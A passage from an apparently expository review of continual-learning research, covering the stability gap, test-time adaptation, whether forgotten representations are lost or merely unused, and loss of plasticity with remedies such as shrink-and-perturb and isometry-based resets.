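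Experiments by Patil and colleagues suggest that a gentler start can partly replace that choice. They compared each layer's activations with those at the end of the first task. When the pixels were scrambled, the first layer's activations changed much less under smoothing than under ordinary training, as expected if that layer's weights were compensating for the new pixel order. When the labels were reassigned, the activations of the layer just before the readout changed much less under smoothing. The final predictions changed by about the same amount under both methods.

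Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues cite evidence from *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) that much of the stability gap arises in the readout. When they froze everything except the readout after the first task, the gap did not consistently shrink, and the network fitted later tasks much less well. Freezing protects the features, but the readout still receives the same large gradients.

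### Learning without labels

When no labels arrive, a network can still update its weights through test-time adaptation, which usually minimises the entropy of its own predictions,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the classes. An influential version, *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021), recomputes the averages that the network uses to standardise its activations from each incoming batch, and trains only the scale and offset applied afterwards. The hope is that uncertain predictions are more often wrong, so that a network which becomes more certain on blurred images also becomes more accurate.

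But low entropy rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. With two classes, A and B, let z be the score in favour of A and p the resulting probability of A. Gradient descent on the entropy changes the score by

αzp(1 − p).

Minimizing the entropy of a classifier's predictions makes a positive score more positive and a negative score more negative. Suppose a classifier gives every A a score of 2 and every B a score of −2, and adaptation can change only an offset that it adds to both. If As and Bs are evenly mixed, the changes cancel. During a run of As, each one raises the offset. With a learning rate of 0.1, the offset exceeds 2 after about 160 As, and the classifier then labels Bs as A too. A run of Bs after that raises the offset further, because their scores are now positive.

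Standardising by batch can also erase a distinction that a unit has learned. If a unit's activation is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a balanced batch has a mean of 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. A batch of only cats has a mean of 1, so every cat ends up at 0 and the unit no longer distinguishes cats from dogs.

Real streams often contain runs of similar examples, since a camera may film the same scene for minutes at a time. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) found that most existing test-time adaptation methods failed badly on such streams. It proposes updating from a small memory with roughly equal numbers of examples from each predicted class. This breaks up the runs, but the balance depends on predictions that a regime change may already have made wrong. A pure concept shift changes the correct labels without changing the distribution of inputs, so no version of the method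 can learn one without labels, just as a detector without labels cannot notice one.

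## Whether the old regime's representations are erased or only unused

The stability gap is usually temporary because training still includes old data or a substitute for it. If a network trains only on the new regime, its accuracy on the old one often falls and stays low. The network may have lost the features it learned for the old regime, or it may still have them but no longer use them. If only the readout has changed, a few labelled examples may restore the old predictions when the old regime returns, but if the features beneath the readout are gone, the network has to learn them again.

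### Three ways to lose an old prediction

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting in terms of features. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as a patch of grass, that a layer represents as a direction in its activations. If fᵢ(x) measures how strongly pattern i is present in input x, the layer's activation is

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …,

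where the vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength of feature i. A readout vector r recovers the first feature if r·a(x) is close to f₁(x).

Take a layer with two units and two features, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0, 1), and a readout r = (1, 0) that recovers the first feature. Training on a new regime can make this prediction fail in three ways:

- The readout changes, for instance to (0, 1), while the features stay the same.
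- The features rotate or change in size. If φ₁ becomes (0, 1) and φ₂ becomes (−1, 0), the old readout returns −f₂, but a new readout of (0, 1) recovers f₁ exactly.
- The first feature shrinks to zero, and no readout can recover it.

The table shows how the usual tools respond if the two features are uncorrelated and equally active.

| What training changed | Network's own readout | Probe fitted before | Probe fitted afterwards | CKA |
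|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the readout | wrong | correct | correct | 1.00 |
| Both features rotate by 90 degrees | wrong | wrong | correct | 1.00 |
| The first feature triples in size | wrong scale | wrong scale | correct | 0.78 |
| The first feature vanishes | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.71 |

CKA does not detect the first two changes and barely distinguishes the last two from each other. Only the probe fitted afterwards distinguishes lost information from the other changes. Refitting the readout applies the same test to the last layer and is used as a repair. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) tests robot-control models in altered scenes, using both probes fitted to familiar scenes and newly fitted probes. The results suggest that information about the altered scenes is misaligned rather than widely lost.

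Features can also start to interfere with each other. Masip and colleagues measure this by a feature's allocated capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

which is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all others. If the two features in the example rotate until they are 45 degrees apart, the capacity of each drops to 0.67. If the first then shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.33.

Masip and colleagues go too far in treating a drop in capacity as damage that no later layer can repair. With φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.71, 0.71), the readout (1, −1) still recovers the first feature exactly, because the second cancels out. Overlap makes an exact readout impossible only when the features are linearly dependent, as when a layer holds more features than it has units. There is evidence that many real networks have such layers.

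A short calculation shows which features are at risk. For a new task with readout w, prediction ŷ and squared error ½(ŷ − y)², a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes each feature vector by

ηfᵢ(x)(y − ŷ)w.

A feature that never occurs in the new regime has fᵢ(x) = 0, so it does not move. Features that occur but have a different role, or none, move along w. In practice, absent features are less protected than this suggests. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every update, shrinks these features too. In deep networks, features also share the weights of earlier layers, and when Masip and colleagues added layers to their model, it showed forgetting even when the tasks shared no features.

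### How much of the loss is in the readout

Masip and colleagues tested these ideas in a small model that represented 80 known features in 20 units and was trained on five tasks in a row. When the tasks shared half their features and used them in unrelated ways, the model lost an average of 26% of its original accuracy on earlier tasks. The loss was 12% when measured with a refitted probe, so roughly half of the forgetting came from a mismatch between the readout and the representations.

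How much the probe lost depended on how the tasks were related. When the tasks shared all features and used them in the same way, accuracy still fell by 21%, but the probe lost almost nothing. The new tasks had strengthened the shared features by about 44%, while the old readouts were still fitted to the weaker signal. CKA stayed high and did not reveal this mismatch. When the tasks used the same features in opposite ways, the features also grew by about 44%, but the probe lost 16% because training had rearranged the features so that they interfered with each other in new ways.

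In a real network, changes in the readout explained less of the lost accuracy. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on five pairs of picture classes and tracked its features with a crosscoder, a tool that finds matching features in several versions of a network. They then built new readouts for the old tasks from the tracked features. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped with the others, whose features had become much weaker. However, they computed these readouts from the crosscoder instead of fitting them to labelled pictures. A fitted readout might have recovered more, since it can give a weak feature a larger weight.

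In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) found that much more was recoverable. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations just after the network had learned a task. The autoencoder re-expresses the activations as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once, so a unit often corresponds to one visual pattern, such as penguins. After the network learned another task, many of these units stopped responding to pictures from the first task.

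The researchers then fitted a linear map that translated the new activations back into the old ones. In one test, a network learned five classes of pictures and then five others. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the first five fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. A probe fitted to the original activations also did much worse on the new ones, but the linear map restored most of its accuracy. A nonlinear map did no better. With Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the network to keep its earlier outputs, accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 90.8%, and the map restored almost all the accuracy that probes had lost.

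Over ten tasks, the map recovered slightly less with each new task under ordinary training and under a replay method called DER++, but its success stayed nearly constant under Learning without Forgetting. DER++ kept the highest accuracy on old tasks, even though Learning without Forgetting best preserved the features.

Filus and colleagues also report that no visual pattern was completely lost, but their criterion makes this almost inevitable. A pattern counts as lost only if the linear map fails to recover it and a new probe has an F1 score of exactly zero, meaning the probe correctly identifies no cases. Random guesses would usually score higher. One of the patterns they describe as decodable had an F1 score of 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

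*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026) reports the most striking gap between a network's own accuracy and that of a probe on its representations. An image network was trained on ten tasks of ten classes each, without any protection against forgetting. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, yet a probe on the last layer still reached 46.8%, compared with 61.6% before the other tasks. Zero accuracy is worse than guessing, which suggests that the readout was now producing only classes from later tasks.

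In the first three of the network's four blocks, probes did as well as before or slightly better, so almost all the damage was in the last block and the readout. A new readout on the frozen network reached 41.5%. This readout and the last-layer probe are both linear classifiers on the same activations, so the five-point difference between them apparently comes from how they were fitted. Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure to access stored knowledge, but they did not compare their network with one that had never learned the first task.

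### Why a successful probe is not enough

Researchers fit a probe with labels from the old task, so the probe itself learns part of that task and can succeed by using features that the network learned for other reasons. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* that this explains most of the apparent robustness of representations.

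They trained a network on 19 tasks with five classes of photographs each. Probe accuracy on a task rose even before the network had trained on it, because features from earlier tasks were already useful. Hess and colleagues therefore measure forgetting relative to what the network gained from the task itself:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after − accuracy just before).

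Suppose that probe accuracy is 70% before a task, 85% just after it and 71% later. The drop is only 14 points, but it is 93% of the gain. If the network's own accuracy goes from 20% to 85% and then to 25%, the drop is 60 points, or 92% of the gain. In the experiment, forgetting as a share of the gain was also about equal for the probe and the network, except in the first few tasks.

To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained more networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after a task, probe accuracy on it was 12 to 23 percentage points higher in the network that had learned it than in the network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was at most about 2 points and usually too small to distinguish from zero. Training on the other tasks was therefore enough to produce almost everything a probe could still find.

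The lost features would have been useful on new tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and fitted one probe to the combined activations of all copies. On a task that no copy had trained on, this probe beat one fitted to an untrained network by 36.5 points. A probe fitted to the final network alone beat the untrained baseline by 24.9 points.

A similar control comes from machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget particular data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained an image network on nine of ten classes, starting from weights trained on a different set of pictures. The network never predicted the missing class, but a probe fitted with all ten labels still identified 45% of the pictures in that class, compared with 98% in a network trained on all ten. Probe accuracy on a class that a network has unlearned should therefore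 be compared with 45%, not with the 10% expected from guessing.

Four unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the unwanted class to almost zero, but probes still identified 70% to 83% of its pictures. The excess over the retrained network's 45% probably comes from the original training on that class. A fifth method brought the probe's accuracy down to 46%, but the network's activations for those pictures still differed from those of retrained networks. Their CKA similarity averaged 0.52, compared with a baseline of 0.80 between networks retrained with different random seeds.

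None of these controls shows that the network itself can use what a probe finds, and the language models studied by Lepori and colleagues often could not. A more convincing test would examine knowledge that no other task could supply and check whether it still influences the network's predictions.

### A grammar with half its rules removed

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to this, using an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. A sequence starts from one of 24 symbols, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of these expands in turn, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. Every symbol at every level has six possible expansions, or synonyms, chosen at random when the grammar is created. No two symbols share an expansion, so the symbols at every level can be worked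 out from the tokens. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, then deleted three of the six expansion rules for every symbol. They continued training for up to ten million updates on sequences that used only the remaining rules. Nothing penalised the deleted rules, and no new rules replaced them.

Suppose symbol A can expand into "b c" or "d e", and the researchers delete the "d e" expansion. They can then test whether the network still writes "d e" and whether it still recognises "d e" as a form of A.

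For the generation test, the researchers had the network generate thousands of sequences and counted how often each level used a deleted rule. The share started at one half and fell quickly to almost zero. It fell first for the rules that produce tokens directly and last for those at the top. The time grew with level ℓ roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With k = 3, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which is weaker at higher levels. A symbol several levels up affects the next token through many possible expansions, so deleting rules there changes the next-token probabilities less. Their argument strictly justifies the formula only for the lowest level.

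For the representation test, they took a sequence x from the reduced grammar and made a copy Rx in which a deleted synonym replaced one expansion, for example "d e" instead of "b c". They standardised the network's d final activations just before the last token and calculated the average overlap,

q = (1/d) · E[h(x)·h(Rx)].

A value near 1 means the network treats the two expansions as equivalent. For comparison, the overlap was also measured after replacing A with a different symbol.

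The overlap stayed near 1 after the network had stopped writing deleted rules, and began to fall towards the value for different symbols only after orders of magnitude more updates. A linear probe gave the same result. The probe was fitted only to sequences with kept rules and tested on sequences with deleted ones, so it could not have learned the deleted rules itself.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the network used this knowledge. They gave it sequences whose earlier part used deleted rules and whose correct continuation used kept rules. To predict the continuation well, the network had to recognise "d e" as A. Its loss stayed close to the lowest possible value until the overlap began to fall, and then rose, so the network's readout had still been using the old representations. The objection of Hess and colleagues hardly applies either, because the grammar assigns pairs to symbols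 at random and the remaining rules therefore give almost no information about what a deleted pair stood for.

### Why the representations drift so late

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change to noise in the weight updates. With Adam, every step has a size of roughly the learning rate η, even when the gradient is small. If the steps keep pointing in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t updates. If their directions are random, the steps partly cancel. The variances of independent steps add up to η²t, so the typical distance is only η√t. To move a distance D, a weight therefore needs

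t ≈ D/η updates if the gradient is consistent, and t ≈ (D/η)² updates if it is only noise.

With η = 0.0001 and D = 0.01, that is 100 updates compared with 10,000. Tripling η divides the first number by three and the second by nine.

The stored number in the running example never drifts away like this, because every observation pulls it back towards the current mean. Deleted rules no longer appear, so no observation pulls back the weights that only those rules use, and small random steps can accumulate.

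The experiments fit this explanation. For learning rates η of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, multiplying time by η aligned the generation curves, and multiplying it by η² aligned the representation curves. The weights' total distance from their pretrained values also grew roughly as √t in the later stage.

The representations' slow fading might still have been a side effect of continued training against the deleted rules. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the training loss to ignore any token whose score was already far below the highest. The model's use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations faded at the same rate as before.

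Weight decay can speed up the loss of the old representations. Every update multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay, so the weights shrink substantially over about 1/(ηλ) updates. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 updates. If noise would take longer than this to erase the representations, they disappear on the timescale of the decay. A pull towards the pretrained weights slowed the loss, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. Neither weight decay nor this pull changed how quickly the network stopped producing deleted rules, because that requires only a small change in the weights.

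### From an artificial grammar to French

In a test on natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then continued training it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the 100th English-only update.

One test of the model's representation of French compared its activations for a sentence with those for the same words shuffled. The two became much more similar only after about 100 updates, which suggests that the model was becoming less sensitive to French word order. At around the same time, French context stopped helping the model predict the rest of a French text. The same pattern appeared when French was the language kept, and when Turkish took the place of French.

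The bilingual results support the order of events but not the full explanation. The gap between the two changes looks smaller than in the grammar, and the researchers did not vary the learning rate to check the square law. They found a similar separation in larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but only in some cases.

In all these experiments, the new regime is a narrower version of the old one. A regime that contradicts the old one may damage representations much sooner. When Luo and colleagues replaced one level of the grammar with new random rules, the network's activations quickly became less sensitive to the symbols at that level and above, which the network then had to relearn. Sensitivity was measured on the new grammar, so the result does not show whether the old associations were gone. But it fits the gradient calculation, in which the features that change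 are those that keep occurring with a new role.

### Stable predictions from drifting representations

Representations can also change while predictions stay the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In several brain areas, they have observed that the neural activity associated with a familiar stimulus or action changes over days or weeks even though behaviour does not.

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, reproduced this in a recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from one moment to the next. The network learned 18 cognitive tasks in succession while replaying examples of earlier ones. Accuracy stayed at 95% or higher on almost every task, but the correlation between the network's activity in the same trials at different stages of training fell steadily with each further task, reaching 0.59 after 17 more tasks. The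 correlation was 0.43 for the timing of individual units' activity and 0.63 for their average activity.

Predictions can stay accurate despite such drift in two simple ways. A readout with weights (1, 0) ignores the second unit, so that unit's activity can change without affecting the prediction. The readout can also change along with the features, because replay keeps training both together. In image networks trained with replay, Si and Qin found that centered kernel alignment (CKA) between stages was much more stable than the correlation of individual activation patterns. This would be expected if part of the drift was a rotation, which doesn't change CKA.

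When Si and Qin penalized drift in the image networks' representation of the first task, accuracy on that task did not change, but accuracy on new tasks fell as the penalty grew stronger. The penalty may have restricted learning in other ways, so this does not prove that drift itself is useful. But it suggests that the pull towards pretrained weights in Luo and colleagues' experiments might have done more harm if the new regime had contained anything new to learn.

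### What a change in error reveals

Any of the three kinds of change can raise error on the old regime, and the representation can change without affecting that error. The speed of relearning seems more informative, because a network that still has the old features should relearn the old regime quickly. Luo and colleagues tested this by taking networks from different points in their training on the reduced grammar and retraining them on the full grammar.

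While the representations were intact, the networks relearned the upper three levels of deleted rules much faster than an untrained network learned them. They lost most of this advantage once the representations had faded. The bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately when it had trained on English alone for 100 updates, but much more slowly when it had done so for 1,000.

Recovery speed can still be a misleading sign of whether a representation survived. The networks always relearned the lowest level of the grammar more slowly than an untrained network learned it, even when probes could read the deleted rules almost perfectly, because they first had to undo training that had made those rules extremely improbable. They also relearned the top level faster than an untrained network learned it, even after the representations of the deleted rules had faded. These relearning tests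 used a single random seed, so the exact times are uncertain.

Fast recovery can also come from knowledge that the regimes share. A model that had seen only English learned French faster than an untrained model did. Relearning the old regime faster than an untrained network learns it is therefore weak evidence that anything specific to that regime survived. A better comparison is a network that had the same training except for the old regime. Hess and colleagues used this control for probes.

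## Losing the ability to learn after many changes

Loss of plasticity means that a network learns new data more slowly or less well than it once did, after many regime changes or just after long training. It is distinct from forgetting, and either problem can occur alone. A network that has forgotten an old regime can often learn the next one without difficulty, and if it learns every new regime as fast as the first, it has lost no plasticity. A network can also lose all plasticity without forgetting anything, which happens if its weights stop responding to data.

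The stored number in the running example never loses its ability to learn, because with a gain of 0.1, each update multiplies its bias by 0.9, however many jumps came before. But a single artificial neuron can stop learning. The most common kind, a ReLU, outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is max(0, w), and the data's mean goes from 3 to 0 and back to 3. While w is positive, gradient descent moves it exactly like the stored number. In the middle regime, w settles near 0, and before long the noise pushes it below 0. The prediction is then 0 for every nearby value of w, so the gradient is zero and w stops moving. When the mean returns to 3, the neuron keeps predicting 0, and its expected squared error stays at 10, the same as the frozen predictor's.

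Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found a gradual version of this failure in standard deep-learning methods. On ImageNet photographs and in reinforcement learning, across many variants of the network and the algorithm, networks became steadily worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network. Small changes can be enough to cause this, as in slowly-changing regression, one of the group's simpler tests. Each input is a string of bits, some random for every example and the others fixed for a long stretch until one of them flips. A separate network with fixed random weights supplies the targets, so the relation between input and target never changes and each flip is only a covariate shift. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, ran this test with a flip every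 1,000 examples, and their small network clearly lost plasticity over 1,000 flips.

### Fitting new data and generalising from it

A network that has lost trainability can no longer reduce its error on new training data. One that still fits the training data may have lost the ability to generalise, in which case it does worse on unseen examples than a fresh network would.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, gave 5,120 pictures of handwritten digits new random labels for every task. Random labels leave nothing to generalise, so accuracy on the training pictures measures only trainability, which is how well the network can still fit data. To test generalisation, researchers more often scramble the pixels in a new way for each task and keep the true labels, so that accuracy on unseen pictures remains meaningful.

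Generalisation can suffer even without a regime change. A network that trains on 10% of an image dataset and then on all of it (a warm start) often ends up less accurate on unseen images than one trained on all the data from the beginning. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies in this setting and in others where data or classes arrived in stages. Methods that reset individual inactive neurons help to preserve trainability but did poorly overall, so a remedy for lost trainability may do little for lost generalisation.

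Comparing accuracy across a sequence of tasks works only if the tasks are equally hard. A safer method is to copy the network at several points in its training and teach every copy the same new task. Wang and colleagues measure the result by the relative gain after k steps of training,

gain = (L₀ − Lₖ)/L₀,

where L₀ is the loss on the new task at the start and Lₖ is the expected loss after k steps. A copy whose loss falls from 2 to 1 and a copy whose loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1 both have a gain of 0.5. Without the division, a network that already did well on the new task would appear to have lost plasticity.

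### Proposed causes and how to measure them

The most intuitive explanation for this loss is that units become dormant, like the stuck neuron. Researchers usually count a unit as dormant if its average absolute activation, divided by the average for its layer, falls below a threshold such as 0.01. In a ReLU network, a unit that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient from the task loss. Many language models use smoother activation functions that are never completely flat, so a low ratio in those models means only that the unit contributes little. A ReLU unit can also fail by being active on every input. It then behaves like a plain weighted sum, and the network loses some of its ability to represent curved relations.

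A layer can also lose variety while all its units stay active, if they come to respond in the same way. Effective rank measures this. Take the table of activations, with one row per input, and compute its singular values, which give the strength of the activity along perpendicular directions. Divide each by their sum to get shares pᵢ. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one direction has 90% of the total strength and the other has 10%, the effective rank is 1.38. A low effective rank suggests that the readout has few distinct features to build a new prediction from.

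Growing weights can slow learning without changing any prediction. Many networks normalise a layer's output, so multiplying the layer's weights by c does not change the network's output. But the gradient becomes c times smaller and the weight vector c times longer, so a step of plain gradient descent rotates the vector only 1/c² as much. If the weights have tripled, each step rotates the vector a ninth as much. Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so with Adam the slowdown is only threefold. Researchers usually track weight growth with the average absolute weight.

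Another explanation involves the curvature of the loss, which is described by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate. Training becomes unstable if λ exceeds 2/α, because each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights barely move along that direction if λ is close to zero. Long training can make a few directions very sharp and many others flat. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue measures the sharpness, and its rank measures how many useful directions remain. One way to calculate this rank is to count the fewest directions whose squared singular values make up 99% of the total.

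Finally, the optimiser's running averages may still reflect old gradients, which can distort the first updates after a switch. But stale averages cannot fully explain a lasting decline, because Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, reset the optimiser at the start of every task and still found a loss of plasticity. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) also reset the optimiser, along with the learning-rate schedule, while fine-tuning language models on a sequence of tasks. Later tasks still became harder to fit, though only slightly, which the paper links to changes in the readout.

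### Which explanations hold up

Wang and colleagues prove that a network can have nearly the highest possible effective rank and still be unable to learn. Their example network has a layer of ReLU units and a readout, and it receives one of n possible inputs. It represents two of these inputs identically, and all its readout weights are zero, so it predicts 0 for every input. The new task requires +1 for one of those two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest.

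Gradient descent can then make no progress. Raising the prediction for the first input requires moving the readout weights along its representation, and lowering the prediction for the second requires moving them by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two changes cancel. The layer below receives no gradient either, because it affects the prediction only through the readout weights, which are zero. With 100 inputs, this network has an effective rank of 98. By contrast, a wide network with random first-layer weights can remove almost all of the error in one step with high probability.

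The proof shows that a high rank does not guarantee plasticity, but a falling rank could still be harmful in ordinary training. To test such measures in practice, Wang and colleagues saved networks at many points in long training sequences and gave them new tasks. They then checked how often each measure correctly predicted which of two networks would gain more from 100 steps of training, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

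| Measure | Slowly-changing regression | Digits with scrambled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98% | 90% |
| Effective rank | 70% | 87% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 75% | 72% |
| Share of active units | 68% | 39% |

On the digits, networks with more active units usually learned less, the reverse of what the dormant-unit explanation predicts. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which plasticity had no consistent relationship with dead units, rank or weight size.

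Optimisation readiness is their own measure. It multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability,

(‖g‖²/L) · ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + V),

where g is the gradient, L the loss, and V the variance of the gradient between small batches. Its success is not surprising, because a small step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times ‖g‖². The measure comes close to observing the first step of learning directly. It also needs labelled data from the new task, as the rank of the Hessian does, whereas effective rank and the share of active units need only inputs. It can reveal that a network is stuck but does not explain why.

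*Local Redundancy* (2026) uses a more general test, which measures how much a network can reduce its loss when fitting random labels. The paper reports that this score predicts later performance better than earlier measures do. For forecasting models, choosing the pretrained version with the highest score led to better adaptation than choosing the one with the lowest validation loss. Like optimisation readiness, the score measures a network's ability to learn but doesn't identify what has damaged that ability.

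Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, argue that the proposed causes have a common effect. Let g now be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs on a set of inputs. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes those outputs by

Δf = −ηKg.

The table K, called the neural tangent kernel, records how far a weight update that improves one output also moves each of the others. If K stretches some directions much more than others, no single learning rate suits them all. For example, if K stretches one direction by a factor of 1 and another by 0.01, then with squared error and a learning rate of η = 1, an error along the first direction disappears in one step, but 37% of an error along the second remains after 100 steps. Dead units and lopsided weights can both make K more uneven.

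This account also fits the counterexample of Wang and colleagues. The kernel of their stuck network has a high rank but is zero along the one direction that the new task needs. A measure of the kernel's weakest direction would detect this problem, but a rank that counts strong directions can miss it.

Rosseau and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has limits. A finite network cannot have an even kernel for every possible set of inputs, and learning useful features always makes the kernel uneven. If the future tasks are unknown, no condition on the weights can guarantee that a network will learn them. An even kernel is therefore a sensible starting point for an unknown task. The theory also does not show that unevenness caused each observed decline.

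None of the simple explanations for lost plasticity fits language models well. In a model with 106 million parameters, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the average weight shrank for 12 cycles of training after plasticity had begun to decline. In one with 53 million, the weights grew while the model was still getting better at learning. More than 95% of the units in one layer of that model became dormant, but a model with 12 million parameters kept losing plasticity without more units becoming dormant. The researchers also found that some attention heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the context or concentrate it on very few positions. These changes came before the decline in plasticity in one model and after it in another.

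Of the individual causes, weight growth probably has the best practical support. Rosseau and colleagues describe an earlier method that normalises each layer and regularly rescales its weights to their initial overall size. When researchers combined it with several other remedies, the differences between those remedies almost vanished. This suggests that weight growth caused much of the loss of learning ability in those tests, though results from language models show that it is not a general explanation.

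### How the remedies work

Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which tracks how active each unit is and periodically gives the least active ones new random weights. In the example above, a neuron stuck at w = −0.2 might restart at 0.5, where it has a gradient again. If the new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, the reset does not disturb current predictions. But a unit that is silent in the current regime may hold something useful for an earlier one, and the reset erases it. A similar method called ReDo gave moderate protection on images in Liu and Mou's tests but did poorly on text. Permanently silent units are less common in transformers, so these methods have less to repair there.

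Shrink and perturb changes every weight at once,

w ← λw + noise,

with λ between 0 and 1. Shrinking undoes weight growth while keeping the relative pattern of the weights, so much of what the network has learned remains. It cannot revive the stuck neuron, since −0.2 becomes −0.1 and the gradient is still zero, but the noise may push the weight above zero. The noise also separates units that have become identical. Too little shrinking restores little plasticity, and too much destroys useful knowledge.

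Weight decay also keeps the weights small. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite *Weight decay improves language model plasticity* (2026), which found that stronger decay can make language models more adaptable even though it raises their pretraining loss. Weight decay can also erase unused representations sooner, as the experiments with deleted grammar rules showed, so it may help a model keep learning but make it lose old knowledge faster.

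Other methods act on the singular values of a layer's weights, the factors by which the layer stretches perpendicular directions. Spectral regularisation adds a penalty that pulls the largest singular value towards 1. This stops the weights from growing in any direction but does nothing for directions that have become too weak. Isometry-based methods pull all the singular values towards 1, for instance by penalising

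‖WᵀW − I‖² = Σ (σᵢ² − 1)²,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the weight matrix W and I is the identity matrix.

Errors pass backwards through a layer to the layers below, which correct them in each direction at a speed proportional to σ², where σ is the layer's singular value for that direction. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5, the layers below learn 16 times as fast in the first direction as in the second. The table shows what each remedy would do if applied fully, ignoring the noise in shrink and perturb.

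| Remedy | Singular values afterwards | Ratio of learning speeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0.5 | 16 |
| Shrinking by half | 1 and 0.25 | 16 |
| Rescaling to the initial overall size | 1.37 and 0.34 | 16 |
| Spectral regularisation | 1 and 0.5 | 4 |
| Isometry | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Han and colleagues apply isometry as a reset when new data arrive. Their method, FIRE, replaces W with the closest matrix whose singular values all equal 1,

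W(WᵀW)^(−1/2).

Choosing the closest such matrix is meant to preserve as much of the old knowledge as possible. FIRE avoids the costly exact calculation by first dividing W by its overall size and then repeating the update

W ← 1.5W − 0.5W(WᵀW).

Each repetition turns a singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which moves it towards 1. In the example, dividing by the overall size gives singular values of 0.97 and 0.24, and five repetitions bring these to 1.00 and 0.98. The procedure adds less than 1% to training time.

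In the warm-start tests, FIRE gave the best results on two of three dataset-network pairs. On the third, which used a small vision transformer, a method that uses the data to decide how far to shrink each weight did better. Han and colleagues also pretrained a 0.1-billion-parameter language model on one set of texts, then continued training on a larger mixture. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse the model did afterwards, but with FIRE it did well even after the longest first stage. Resetting the whole model did badly because it discarded everything learned so far. All these tests kept the old data available during later training, so they do not show how much a network would forget with FIRE if that data were unavailable.

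Rosseau and colleagues instead apply the isometry penalty throughout training. The penalty can revive dead units because it acts directly on the weights, even when a unit's output is inactive. When active units change, the penalty rotates a dead unit's weights to keep them perpendicular to the others, which may bring the unit back into the range where it responds. This effect depends on the other units. For the lone neuron at w = −0.2, the penalty (w² − 1)² would push w towards −1, and the neuron would stay dead.

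Han and colleagues found that a similar continuous penalty slowed learning compared with an occasional reset. Rosseau and colleagues keep the penalty out of Adam's running averages so it does not distort the size of the ordinary updates. Their method matched or beat the alternatives across 200 random-label tasks and across 1,000 tasks with scrambled pixels. It also kept an agent learning through 20 cycles of four simple video games, while the standard agent gradually lost the ability to learn.

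### Whether abrupt changes are to blame

Most of this research switches abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou tested whether this abruptness causes networks to lose the ability to learn. On the random-label digits, a network with four layers of 256 units fitted the first tasks perfectly. Its accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 changes and reached chance level after 50.

For the gradual version, they turned the old labels into the new ones in small steps. A setting a rises from 0 to 1, and the network trains on the target

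(1 − 2a)·old label + 2a·u for a up to 1/2,

(2a − 1)·new label + (2 − 2a)·u after that,

where u gives each of the ten digits the same probability. When a rose in steps of 0.02, accuracy stayed close to 100%, although one comparison showed a slight decline after the 35th task. Larger steps protected the network less. In a text task, where the network had to learn a new cipher each time, Liu and Mou instead replaced old examples with new ones a few at a time, and again smaller steps worked better.

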